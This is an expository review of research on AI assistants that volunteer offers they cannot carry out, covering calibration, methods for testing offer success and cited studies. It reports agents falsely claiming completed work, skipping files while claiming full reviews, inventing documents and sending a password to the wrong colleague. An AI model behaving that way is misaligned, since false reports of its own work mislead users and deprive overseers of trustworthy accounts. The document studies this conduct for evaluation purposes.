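In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and stated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For four models that answered without reasoning, stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On a ten-level confidence scale, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the choice. A measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers showed no consistent gap. *Causal Evidence that Language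 Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which measured confidence before models had the option to abstain, also argues that they use an internal confidence signal when deciding whether to do so.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a model could withhold the answers it is least sure of and still use the same cut-off whatever the penalty. However, Kumaran's result suggests a problem with asking a model about its own offers. If stated confidence mostly reflects readiness to commit to an answer or offer, a model that has just made an offer may report high confidence in it whether or not it can do the task. This is a guess, because both studies used exam-style questions.

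Even a trustworthy estimate may cover the wrong tasks. A researcher's test set might consist of trivia and code, while an assistant's offers are mostly summaries and spreadsheets. The assistant also chooses which tasks to offer. If it tends to offer the tasks it is confident about, its offers will include too many of the tasks it overrates, so it will be more overconfident about its offers than about a random set of tasks. But an assistant that mostly offers what it does well could fail half of a researcher's tasks and hardly any of the tasks it offers.

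### From a conversation to a success rate

Suppose a user asks how to split the costs of a group holiday. The assistant explains, then adds, "Want me to make a spreadsheet that shows who owes whom?"

A tester needs many conversations in which neither the user nor the tester asks for offers. Real conversations are best, if the users consent. Otherwise, the tester can send real opening messages to the product and let it reply. The tester must leave the deployment unchanged, because even adding "be proactive" to the instructions would spoil the measurement.

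The tester then extracts every offer. Searching for phrases such as "Want me to" would miss some. Tang and colleagues searched old ChatGPT conversations for empty commitments and estimated that 14% of the replies with an empty commitment contained none of their cue words.

Before anyone runs the task, the tester writes down what will count as success. For the holiday spreadsheet, the file might have to open, contain every expense the user mentioned and give the correct balances. A tester who decided this afterwards could accept a result that only looks good. The tester should check the file itself, because the assistant's description of it may be wrong.

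Next, the tester copies the conversation at the point of the offer and replies "Yes, please." The copy must keep whatever the product would keep, including private reasoning and stored notes. The tester accepts every offer, including ones many users would decline, so that the result reflects how well the assistant does the work and not how attractive it makes the offer sound. If the assistant asks a reasonable question, such as which currency to use, a scripted user answers from a prepared set of facts. If the assistant backs out, the offer has failed because the user doesn't get what was offered, although admitting the problem is better than faking the work.

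The tester repeats this process from fresh copies, perhaps ten times per offer. A single run can't distinguish an offer that works nine times in ten from one that works half the time. Ten runs usually can, but they can't measure very low success rates precisely. An offer with a 5% chance of success will fail all ten runs about 60% of the time.

In another copy of the conversation, where the assistant never does the task, the tester asks for the probability that the assistant will pass the written test if the user accepts. This question needs its own copy because it could change how the model does the work. The tester can also ask it in a copy with the offer deleted, describing the task in the same words. If that estimate is much lower, making the offer probably inflated the model's confidence.

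### Scoring 100 offers

The offer success rate is the share of offers that the assistant carries out successfully when the user accepts them. If each offer is run several times, it is the average of the offers' individual success rates.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 offers. Sixty each have a 90% chance of success, and the other 40 each have a 5% chance. On average, 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.05 = 56 succeed, so the expected offer success rate is 56%. If the assistant states 85% confidence in every offer, its average confidence is 29 points too high. Dropping the 40 unlikely offers would raise the expected rate to 90% and lose only two successes on average.

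To calculate calibration error, the tester usually sorts the offers into bands by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band. The calibration error is the average size of these gaps, ignoring their signs and giving more weight to bands with more offers. Here every offer falls in the same band, so the calibration error equals the gap between the two overall averages, 29 points.

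The Brier score measures the error of each estimate separately and then averages the errors. Each error is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a lower score is better. The next table compares three ways the assistant could have stated its confidence in the same 100 offers.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
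|---|---|---|---|
| 85% for every offer | 29 points | 0.331 | 0.50 |
| 56% for every offer | 0 | 0.246 | 0.50 |
| 90% for the good offers, 5% for the bad ones | 0 | 0.073 | 0.91 |

The second row also shows perfect calibration with no discrimination. The estimate is 34 points too low for the good offers and 51 points too high for the bad ones.

As with the two Django bugs, chance keeps the AUROC in the third row below 1, and it also keeps the Brier score above 0. For an offer with stated probability *p* and true success rate *q*, the expected squared error is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on *p* and averages 0.073 here. In the first row, the remaining 0.258 of the Brier score comes from wrong estimates, nearly all of it from the 40 offers that usually fail.

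If a tester takes a random sample of a hundred of an assistant's offers and runs each one once, the estimated overall success rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Running each offer an unlimited number of times would reduce the error only to about 4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which offers happened to be in the sample. The tester should therefore collect more conversations to estimate the overall rate, and use repeated runs to find out which offers are bad.

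### Recognising an offer

Some offers, such as "I can help you take this further", name no task, so a lenient grader could pass nearly any reply to the user's "yes". The tester should leave these offers out of the success rate but report how many there were, since a model could otherwise improve its score by making vaguer offers. For borderline offers, such as "Want me to tidy up this budget?", two people could independently write down the least that a reasonable user would expect. If they disagree, the offer counts as vague.

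Other offers depend on what the user sends next, such as "Send me your contract and I'll flag the risky clauses." To test this offer, the tester has to supply a contract rather than just reply "yes," and the assistant may do much better on a two-page lease than on a 90-page merger agreement. The test would be fairest with documents typical of the product's users, as long as the tester picks them before seeing any results.

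Tang and colleagues excluded commitments that depend on the user's next message, which include offers. In their setup with no tools and no information about the situation, such commitments made up 46.9% of what the models committed to do after the current reply. Scoring offers with their checker would therefore require carrying out the task first.

The checker is still a useful model for finding them, because Tang and colleagues compared its labels with human ones. Two annotators each labelled 200 replies from the benchmark, 100 of them shared, without seeing the checker's labels. They agreed almost perfectly, so people can apply the definitions consistently. Their kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.94 for the overall outcome and 1.00 for false completion claims.

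The automatic labels were less accurate. The detector, a model that flags replies containing promises, had a precision of 0.94, meaning that 94% of the replies it flagged contained a promise. Its recall was 0.69, so it missed 31% of the replies that contained one. The checker's final verdict on whether a reply had failed had a recall of 0.92 but a precision of 0.69. The checker typically erred by labeling an honest "I can't do that" or a clarifying question as an empty commitment.

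On the old ChatGPT logs, precision fell to 14.3%. Many of the false alarms were lines in emails or stories that users had asked for, even though the detector's instructions said to ignore such text and gave the example of "I will follow up next week" in a cover letter. A detector of offers could likewise wrongly flag "Would you like me to call you on Thursday?" in a draft to a client.

Part of the collapse probably comes from how rare real promises were in those logs. Suppose a detector finds 69% of the replies that contain a promise and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. If 300 of 1,000 replies contain a promise, it will flag about 207 correctly and one wrongly, which is almost perfect precision. If only four of 10,000 do, it will flag about three correctly and ten wrongly, and its precision will fall to about 20%.

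Volunteered offers are probably much more common in ordinary chats than promises of later action, which would make this problem milder. But the detector's precision and recall on benchmark replies cover only promises that don't depend on the user's next message, so they don't measure how well it finds offers. A tester would have to check that by hand on a random sample from the same product.

### Experiments that carry out proposals

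*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test in which offers are accepted and carried out. In 143 scenarios, an assistant watches a simulated user, played by GPT-5-mini, move between phone apps. It can propose a task, such as adding soap to a shopping list after a flatmate's message says there is none left. If the user accepts, the assistant does the task, and a program checks whether the user's goal has been met. The table gives percentages for five of the seven models, over four runs of each scenario.

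| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Scenarios successful | Successful at least once in four runs | Successful in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8 | 78.2 | 42.0 | 60.8 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1 | 67.1 | 42.1 | 64.3 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 | 28.1 | 70.2 | 37.4 | 57.3 | 17.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5 | 63.7 | 18.5 | 35.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2 | 17.6 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 0.7 |

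The last two columns show how misleading a single run could be. Claude succeeded at least once in most scenarios, but fewer than one in five scenarios had four successful runs out of four.

None of these columns measures how often offers succeed, because a scenario fails if the assistant never proposes anything, and a scenario with three accepted proposals still counts only once. The simulated user also has instructions to reject vague proposals and any that need more than the available apps, which filters out many of the offers most likely to fail. Simulated users accepted 64% of Qwen's proposals, but Qwen succeeded in under 19% of scenarios. Nathani and colleagues conclude that small models struggle more with doing the task than with working out what the user wants.

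Acceptance also depends heavily on which model plays the user. On 50 of the scenarios, GPT-5-mini accepted 79.8% of Claude's proposals, while Claude as the user accepted only 49.5%. Claude's success rate as the assistant fell from 45.5% to 26.0% when Claude replaced GPT-5-mini as the user, though its abilities were the same. Having the user accept every offer removes this dependence on the user model.

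One result bears more directly on whether assistants adjust their offers to their abilities. When the researchers forced up to 40% of tool calls to fail, the assistants kept making proposals at about the same rate. Claude had little reason to propose less, because it still succeeded in 40% to 45% of scenarios. But Llama 3.2 3B didn't propose less either, even though its success rate fell from 20% to 8%. It may not have had time to notice the failures, because each run lasted at most ten turns.

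*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests a later generation of models on office work. An agent reads a simulated employee's emails, chats and files and lists the tasks that need doing. It then attempts them in new sessions, and a program compares the emails, documents and business records before and after. Across 17 models, the agents fully completed 49.8% of the 4,943 tasks they attempted. In 5.3% of cases, they reported the work as done without making any change that could count toward the task. A tester who relied on their reports would have scored these cases as successes.

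That 49.8% resembles an offer success rate, but it too leaves out many proposals. The agents attempted only the tasks that matched a hidden list of real ones, so there are no results for the 1,663 tasks they listed by mistake, mostly requests that someone had already answered. The tasks also came from requests in the employee's workspace, and the agents had instructions to look for them. An assistant that suggests a spreadsheet in a chat has much more freedom in what it proposes.

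The agents stopped to ask a question or reported that they couldn't continue in another 17.9% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 41.0% of its tasks. Chen and colleagues give little or no credit for this, since the workspace contained what the agent needed. In a chat, the user could answer the question, so a tester's rules about questions could greatly change a cautious model's score.

Models that were good at choosing tasks weren't necessarily good at doing them. Across the 17 models, the correlation between the accuracy of the task list and the quality of the work was only 0.27. Without the three models that were worst at finding tasks, it was −0.30. Neither figure is precise with so few models, but a tester can't tell whether a model can do a task from how sensible its offer sounds.

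### Trivial offers and missed offers

An assistant that only ever offers to shorten its last reply could have an offer success rate of 100%. Counting successes wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the assistant could make this offer in every conversation and have more successes than the one in the 100-offer example. The tester also needs to know whether the offers were worth making. People could read each conversation, without seeing the result or knowing which model made the offer, and rate how useful the offer would be if it worked.

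Missed offers are harder to measure, because the tester has to know what the assistant could have proposed. Chen and colleagues can count them because they built the workplace and know all 120 tasks in it. GPT-6.1 Sol overlooked about one task per run and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 60. No such list exists for a chat about holiday costs, but the tester could build one by asking several models and a few people what would help this user, then running every suggestion in the same deployment. A task would count as a missed offer if raters found it useful, the deployment completed it in, say, at least 80% of runs, and the assistant never proposed it.

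By this standard, dropping the 40 bad offers in the 100-offer example wouldn't create missed offers, even though it would lose two successes. Dropping useful offers from the 60 good ones would create missed offers. The assistant doesn't have to make every possible offer, since six good suggestions after a reply could be more annoying than none. The number of missed offers is therefore mainly useful for comparing assistants that make about the same number of offers.

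### Can assistants answer the questions they suggest?

Many chatbots show questions that the user could ask next. A user who taps one will expect an answer, even though these questions aren't quite offers. The prompts that generate them can have aims that a question could meet even if the chatbot couldn't answer it. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot, reproduces a prompt for six follow-up questions that should "pique the user's interest" and make the user want to keep using the chatbot. Two of the six must be on a completely new topic. The prompt in *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024) asks for questions that help users explore an Adobe product and its capabilities.

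A model can also write a question that has no good answer. *Reverse Question Answering* (2024) gave models an answer and asked them to write a matching question. Where GPT-4 failed, nearly 60% of its questions were unanswerable, for reasons such as ambiguity or a false assumption. The researchers examined only 30 questions per model, and GPT-4 is now old. Still, when an assistant can't answer a question it suggested, the tester should record whether the assistant lacked the ability or the question was bad.

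*Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether a system can answer its own suggestions. The tests used business assistants, built on GPT-4o, that answer questions about invoices and orders by calling tools. When an assistant couldn't answer a user's question, it suggested a similar one. The researchers then ran the suggestion and had a model sort the result into one of three categories: the assistant had no way to work out the answer with its tools, it had a way but found no data, or it gave a meaningful answer.

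A tool for running Python code again increased the number of real user questions the invoice assistant could answer, from 391 to 488 out of 2,029.

With general instructions and a fixed set of examples, the assistants often suggested questions they couldn't answer, especially about orders. Spaeh and colleagues argue that a model can't easily judge beforehand whether it can answer a question, because it sees little of the data and may not understand how the tools work together. The judgment is much easier afterwards, when there is a record of tool calls and results. They therefore had the system use these records to label past questions as answered or not. Before each new suggestion, they gave it the most relevant examples, up to five it had answered and five it couldn't. This raised the share of answerable suggestions on all three assistants. On one of them, about 500 past questions were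 enough for a clear improvement.

The new suggestions even did better than repeating the most similar question the assistant had answered before. Some of those repeats failed because the assistant couldn't answer the same kind of question consistently. Spaeh and colleagues think the examples led the model to suggest safer questions, which could have made the suggestions trivial, so they also measured how close each suggestion was in meaning to the user's original question. Their method's suggestions were closer overall than those of both alternatives, so it wasn't just producing easy but unrelated questions.

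The results don't show how many of the answers were right. The labelling model judged only whether the assistant had understood the question and given a meaningful answer, so a confident but wrong invoice total could pass. The researchers also didn't ask the assistants how likely they were to answer each suggestion, so the results don't show whether an assistant had any sign that a suggestion would fail when it made it.

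## What happens after the user accepts an offer the assistant cannot keep?

Suppose an assistant with no web access offers to read a software library's online documentation and check the user's code against it, and the user says yes. The assistant may admit that it can't open the page, ask the user for more input, do a different task, or produce something that plainly doesn't work. Or it may claim that it read the documentation and that the code is fine.

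If the assistant immediately admits it can't do the task, the user wastes one message and learns which offers to ignore in future. The other outcomes are worse for the user, who learns nothing from some of them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of all these outcomes from WildChat, whose assistants had no tools. The users had requested these tasks themselves, but the examples still show how an assistant handles a task it can't do, whoever proposed it.

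One user linked to two data files and asked the assistant to compare them. The assistant asked for the files as attachments, but when the user asked how to attach them, it replied that it couldn't receive files. Asking for more input is reasonable if the input makes the task possible, but this request only gave the user more to do.

Another user asked for 56^79 times 9206 and got a Python script. When the user asked what the script would print, the assistant said it couldn't run it. A substitute like this is nearly useless to anyone who can't run Python. It also leaves the user unsure whether the assistant can't do the calculation or has misunderstood the request.

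Even when users can see that a task has failed, they may not know why. An assistant that couldn't open a weather dataset guessed its column names and wrote a program that crashed. It then told the user to make sure those columns existed in the data, which suggested that the problem was the dataset rather than the assistant's guess.

A false report of success can do the most harm because the user stops looking for another way to get the task done. One user asked an assistant for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the assistant said it had set one for 2pm. The user could easily have set a phone alarm instead, but would have had no reason to until the reminder failed to arrive. Some users never find out that the assistant failed, such as a trainee doctor whose simulated patient mixes the symptoms of two diseases.

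### What users learn from a failure

Users can learn to discount later offers only if they notice the failure and blame it on the assistant's limits rather than their own wording or data. Both are easy when the assistant admits it cannot do the task, but a false report of success hides the failure.

O'Brien and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this from a screen of 11,429 conversations involving Python code. In 450 of them, the user seemed to expect something the assistant couldn't do. The table shows the four most common expectations. Each internet address counts as one user, and a conversation counts as containing a refusal if the assistant said anywhere in it that it was unable to do something.

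| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | Assistant refused | Users who showed the same expectation in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Producing images or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

A few users also expected the assistant to remember earlier conversations, control their computer or have information about the latest version of a library. These counts don't measure how often users were mistaken, because the screening missed some cases and some users may only have been testing the assistant.

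O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users correct their mistaken beliefs about images because a text-only assistant can't easily fake a picture. Users kept asking it to read web pages, which it can easily pretend to have done. If so, the harder a failure is to see, the more likely users are to accept another bad offer.

The data fit other explanations too. Users who got a clear refusal may have left for another assistant, and would then not appear again, whatever they had learned. Assistants refused calculations about as rarely as web pages, yet only half as many users came back with another calculation. O'Brien and colleagues usually left out conversations where the user accepted a program in place of a picture or a result, which raises the refusal rates for everything in the table except web pages.

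Many current assistants can do all four of these things, so these particular mistakes are dated, but the general problem remains because similar-looking chat products have different tools. Someone used to an assistant that can read web pages may well believe another assistant that offers to read one, even when it can't.

### Carrying on past an impossible step

In a longer task, an assistant may reach the impossible part only after several steps. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what models do at that point. They ran agents in simulated workplaces, websites and operating systems, and saved the instructions, history and current screen at moments when a model was likely to go wrong. They then gave each snapshot to a model and asked for its next action.

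In one group of these moments, the environment makes the goal impossible, as when the model is asked to fill in a field that doesn't exist on the page. A response counts as faithful if the model reports that the task is infeasible, and as hallucinated if the model acts on something that isn't there, for example by clicking a button it assumes exists. If the model keeps searching without doing either, the response counts as incomplete.

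Across the models tested, 35% to 65% of responses to impossible goals were hallucinated, including 59% for GPT-4o and 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the other responses were incomplete rather than faithful (honest). Zhang and colleagues also publish an average score, which appears to count a faithful response as 1 and an incomplete one as 0.5. The share of faithful responses is then 2*U* + *h* − 1, where *U* is the average score and *h* is the share of hallucinated responses. For GPT-4o this gives 2 × 0.243 + 0.593 − 1, or about 8%. It gives 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost zero for GPT-4o mini.

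These figures overstate how often agents go wrong over a whole task, because Zhang and colleagues picked moments that tend to cause hallucinations. A single action also can't show whether an agent that is still searching would eventually give up and tell the user. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time, and all the models are now old. Still, an agent's own confidence may give it little warning, since the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident even during coding tasks they were failing.

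An assistant that carries on anyway can also do damage that the user never agreed to risk. In one simulated office, an agent had to message two colleagues, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, but the click failed. The screen still showed Mike's chat, but the agent went ahead and sent Mark's password to Mike.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what models report after attempting impossible tasks. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing document. In one type of task, the instructions said that an attached file contained everything needed, but none of the tools for reading it worked. GPT-4.1 gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 27.5% of these tasks, and Kimi K2 did so in 97.5%.

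Guo and colleagues found that when agents had no way to download a document, some wrote one themselves, saved it and carried on as if it were the original. The researchers counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the contents were invented, so the fabrications they report are clear. A made-up file can do more harm than a made-up sentence, because someone may open it months later without seeing the conversation.

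In their tasks, agents concealed failures more often when the answer had to follow a strict format, such as multiple choice. Similarly, an assistant that offers "a one-word verdict on each contract" leaves itself little room to say that it couldn't open one of them.

Later models still report work they haven't done. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. The model used up its query quota, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested songs on Spotify but abandoned the removals after a warning. It marked the task complete and reported only the additions. *AgentDecept* tests agents under pressure, and *DecepEval* (2026) found more deception when instructions gave agents a reason to overstate their progress than when the instructions were neutral.

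### False reports about feasible work

Agents also give false reports when nothing stops them from doing the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which tests for this with five file-review tasks: a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release software, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work. Each task involves 100 to 519 files, and the agent must write a one-page brief and explain what its review covered.

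The researchers tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, and ran each task 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a disabled fraud alarm.

A program checked which files each agent had opened. The test was lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent's tools returned even one line that appeared in no other file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's brief and final message with the list of unopened files and judged whether the agent had admitted to not opening them, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed a full review.

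| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents failed to open every file in 67.9% of runs. Of those runs, 80.4% were misleading, meaning the agent claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs, said it had read them all in full, and missed all three faulty ones.

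Some misleading reports contained no false statement. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them. To notice this from the report, a user would have to know that compiling a file doesn't show the model what is in it.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that opened every file. Most of the difference probably comes from skipped reading rather than the claim itself, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, partly because many of those runs were on the proof task, where the defects were especially hard to find, but their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

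The lenient criterion makes 67.9% a low estimate of incomplete reading. An agent that read one line of each file could claim to have read them all without counting as misleading, and only 19.3% of runs covered every line. But Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how an assistant would behave after offering to summarise a three-page letter.

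OverclaimBench also can't show how often agents lie about impossible offers. The researchers requested every task, and all the files fit within each proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Those agents could have opened every file or said which ones they had skipped. An agent can't finish an impossible task, but it may get an error message that makes the limit easier to notice and report. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that many agents ignore such messages, though they tested older models. Neither study shows whether an assistant reports more or less honestly on work it proposed itself. OverclaimBench does show that a user can't take a current agent's report as proof that it did what it offered to do.

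A further experiment suggests that as failures become rarer, users can become less likely to hear about those that remain. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models again, either forbidding them to hand work to helper agents or requiring it. With helpers, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Overall, misleading reviews fell from 46% of runs to about 30%.

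### False claims of ability in long conversations

Over months of conversation, users can also keep believing that an assistant has abilities it lacks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people. Where the model was known, most messages were from conversations with GPT-4o. An automatic classifier found that the chatbot misrepresented its abilities in an average of 36.7% of its messages per participant, and at least five times with every participant.

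That rate doesn't apply to ordinary users, because the participants had reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and many came from a support group for such people. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Their category is broader than offers and promises. It includes commitments the chatbot can't keep, such as a promise of privacy, but also romantic roleplay in which the chatbot describes physical acts.

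The classifier also flagged too many messages. In a small check, human raters agreed with only five of its 14 flags for this category. If that share held for all the flagged messages, the true rate would be about 13%, but with so few messages checked, it could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. The raters also often disagreed with one another, and Moore and colleagues think the majority was wrong to reject at least one of the flags.

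Conversations tended to continue longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities. This doesn't show that the false claims kept people talking, since people already absorbed in a conversation may also have drawn out more of them. But the claims evidently didn't drive these users away. One of them noticed that the chatbot kept changing its account of what it could access ("sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't"), but insisted in the same message that the chatbot had access to all of it.

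## Why does overclaiming persist after fine-tuning?

Developers can use fine-tuning to teach an assistant what it can't do, yet fine-tuned assistants still overclaim. There are five plausible explanations, and several could be true at once. Models imitate people, who can do things an assistant can't. Raters judge an offer before anyone accepts it. Scoring rewards guessing and confident wording. A model's knowledge of itself goes out of date. And companies may benefit when an offer prolongs a conversation.

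Hardly any of the evidence comes from offers that assistants volunteered. Most of it measures confidence in exam answers, and the rest concerns promises that assistants were asked to make or false statements about other things. All five explanations are therefore still hypotheses about why assistants make bad offers.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning seems to leave some overconfidence in place and create some of its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after the fine-tuning that turned them into assistants. It measures each model's confidence in every option on four-option exam questions. It also tests the fine-tuned models with and without the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The table shows the calibration error in percentage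 points, averaged over the six models.

| Measure of confidence | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no chat format | Fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives each option | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an option is correct | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Percentage the model states | 39 | 55 | 61 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 45 | 50 |

Fine-tuning made calibration worse on all four measures, although the models answered more questions correctly. The stated percentages were poor even before fine-tuning. Since one option in four is right, a model would get the same 61-point error by stating 86% for every option.

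The fine-tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on the measure. An offer always appears in the assistant's own turn, so making one might in itself raise the assistant's confidence that it can do the task. However, the experiment covered only exam answers.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration declines because training improves what developers measure, and they generally don't measure calibration.

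The type of training also matters. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same mathematics problems. Before the model began to reason, they measured how strongly its probabilities favoured a few candidates for the first piece of its reply, and checked how well this predicted which problems it would solve.

The original model's AUROC was 0.594. It fell to 0.526 after fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions, and to 0.320 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. It rose to 0.644 after on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own attempts and learns from the probabilities a stronger model assigns at each step.

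After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.255 on the largest of the four problem sets, which is below 0.5 and means the model was more confident about the problems it would fail. Reversing the signal would give 0.745, so the training hadn't destroyed the information. The same model's confidence was the most useful of all for choosing among finished solutions. But an assistant makes an offer before it has done the work, which is when this signal was most misleading. The result comes from one small model, and the signal is not a confidence that the model states.

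### Imitating people

In the text that models learn from, people who write "I'll remind you tomorrow" can usually do it, and people who say they have "thought of a word" usually have. A model trained to continue such text will write the same sentences even in a product with no scheduler or hidden memory.

The calibration errors before fine-tuning fit this explanation. The models' probabilities for the options were fairly accurate, but their stated confidence was not, as one would expect if they had copied how people talk about being sure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests models do this. However, models without fine-tuning also follow instructions poorly, and they could have produced the same numbers by responding badly to the request for a percentage.

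The benchmark of requested promises by Tang and colleagues gives mixed support to the idea that a model copies what a person in its role would say. Consistent with that idea, general assistants rarely made empty promises that a colleague would act, which come more naturally from a support agent. But the support agents failed less often than the general assistants in most setups. Simple imitation would suggest more empty promises from support agents, because human support staff can arrange callbacks. Imitation may better explain what models promise than how often they promise it.

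One test would be to give a model that has had no fine-tuning the start of a conversation in which a user asks an AI assistant with no scheduler for a reminder. If the model rarely promised one, and such promises became common only after preference training, imitation could not be the main cause. If the model did promise one, it might be copying older chatbots, whose replies are now part of the text on the internet.

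### Judging the offer before the work

Suppose a rater compares two replies about splitting the costs of a holiday, and one ends with an offer to make a spreadsheet. The rater never sees the spreadsheet. If the offer makes the reply look more helpful, training will reinforce it, even if the assistant can't make spreadsheets.

A rater who judges immediately adds the same amount, *b*, to the score for every attractive offer. A rater who waited for the result would add *pv* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, where *p* is the chance of success, *v* is the value of a working spreadsheet and *c* is the penalty for a failed one. If *v* and *c* are equal, an offer raises this second score on average only when it succeeds more than half the time. The immediate score doesn't depend on *p*, so training on it can't teach the model which offers to avoid.

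In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed how much the timing of feedback can matter. They trained small Llama models as shopping advisers. The adviser could see the features of three products, while a simulated customer had to rely on what the adviser said. A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price.

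When a simulated rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during training but the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the adviser falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. Liang and colleagues then showed the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase before it judged the conversation. Satisfaction and purchase value then rose together, and the adviser admitted that none of the televisions had 8K. The advisers trained with simulated outcomes also did better in a study with real users.

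These advisers misdescribed products rather than their own abilities, and the models were small and are now old. The mechanism should still apply to offers, because an offer also raises expectations that only a later event can confirm. Researchers could test this by training two copies of an assistant, one on ratings of the reply alone and the other on ratings given after someone has accepted the offer and seen the result. If both copies' offers succeeded equally often, the timing of feedback would not be the problem.

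### Scores that reward guessing

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting each of ten exam questions right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing every time earns three points on average, while honestly answering "I don't know" every time earns none.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing is a better strategy than abstaining on any test scored simply as right or wrong, because an abstention always scores zero while the best available guess has some chance of scoring one. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but an honest abstention might still score lower under its scoring guide than a fair answer that contained made-up facts.

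They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering with confidence *c* is then *c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. At a 75% threshold, the penalty is three points (the paper lists two, which appears to be a slip), so each guess at 30% confidence would lose 1.8 points on average.

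This argument applies less directly to offers than to answers, because exams don't deduct points when an assistant fails to suggest, say, a spreadsheet. It better explains why a model trained to attempt everything will produce something instead of backing out once the user accepts an offer. The habit of attempting everything might carry over to what the model offers, but Kalai and colleagues don't test that.

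Search-R1, a search agent, is an extreme example of such training. It was rewarded for exactly matching the right answer and never for answering "unknown". *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested it on unanswerable questions with a search tool that refused to return results for them. Search-R1 abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers 94% of the time. Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained an average of 83.7% of the time after the same refusals. These models differ from Search-R1 in many ways besides their rewards, so the comparison can't show that the reward caused the gap.

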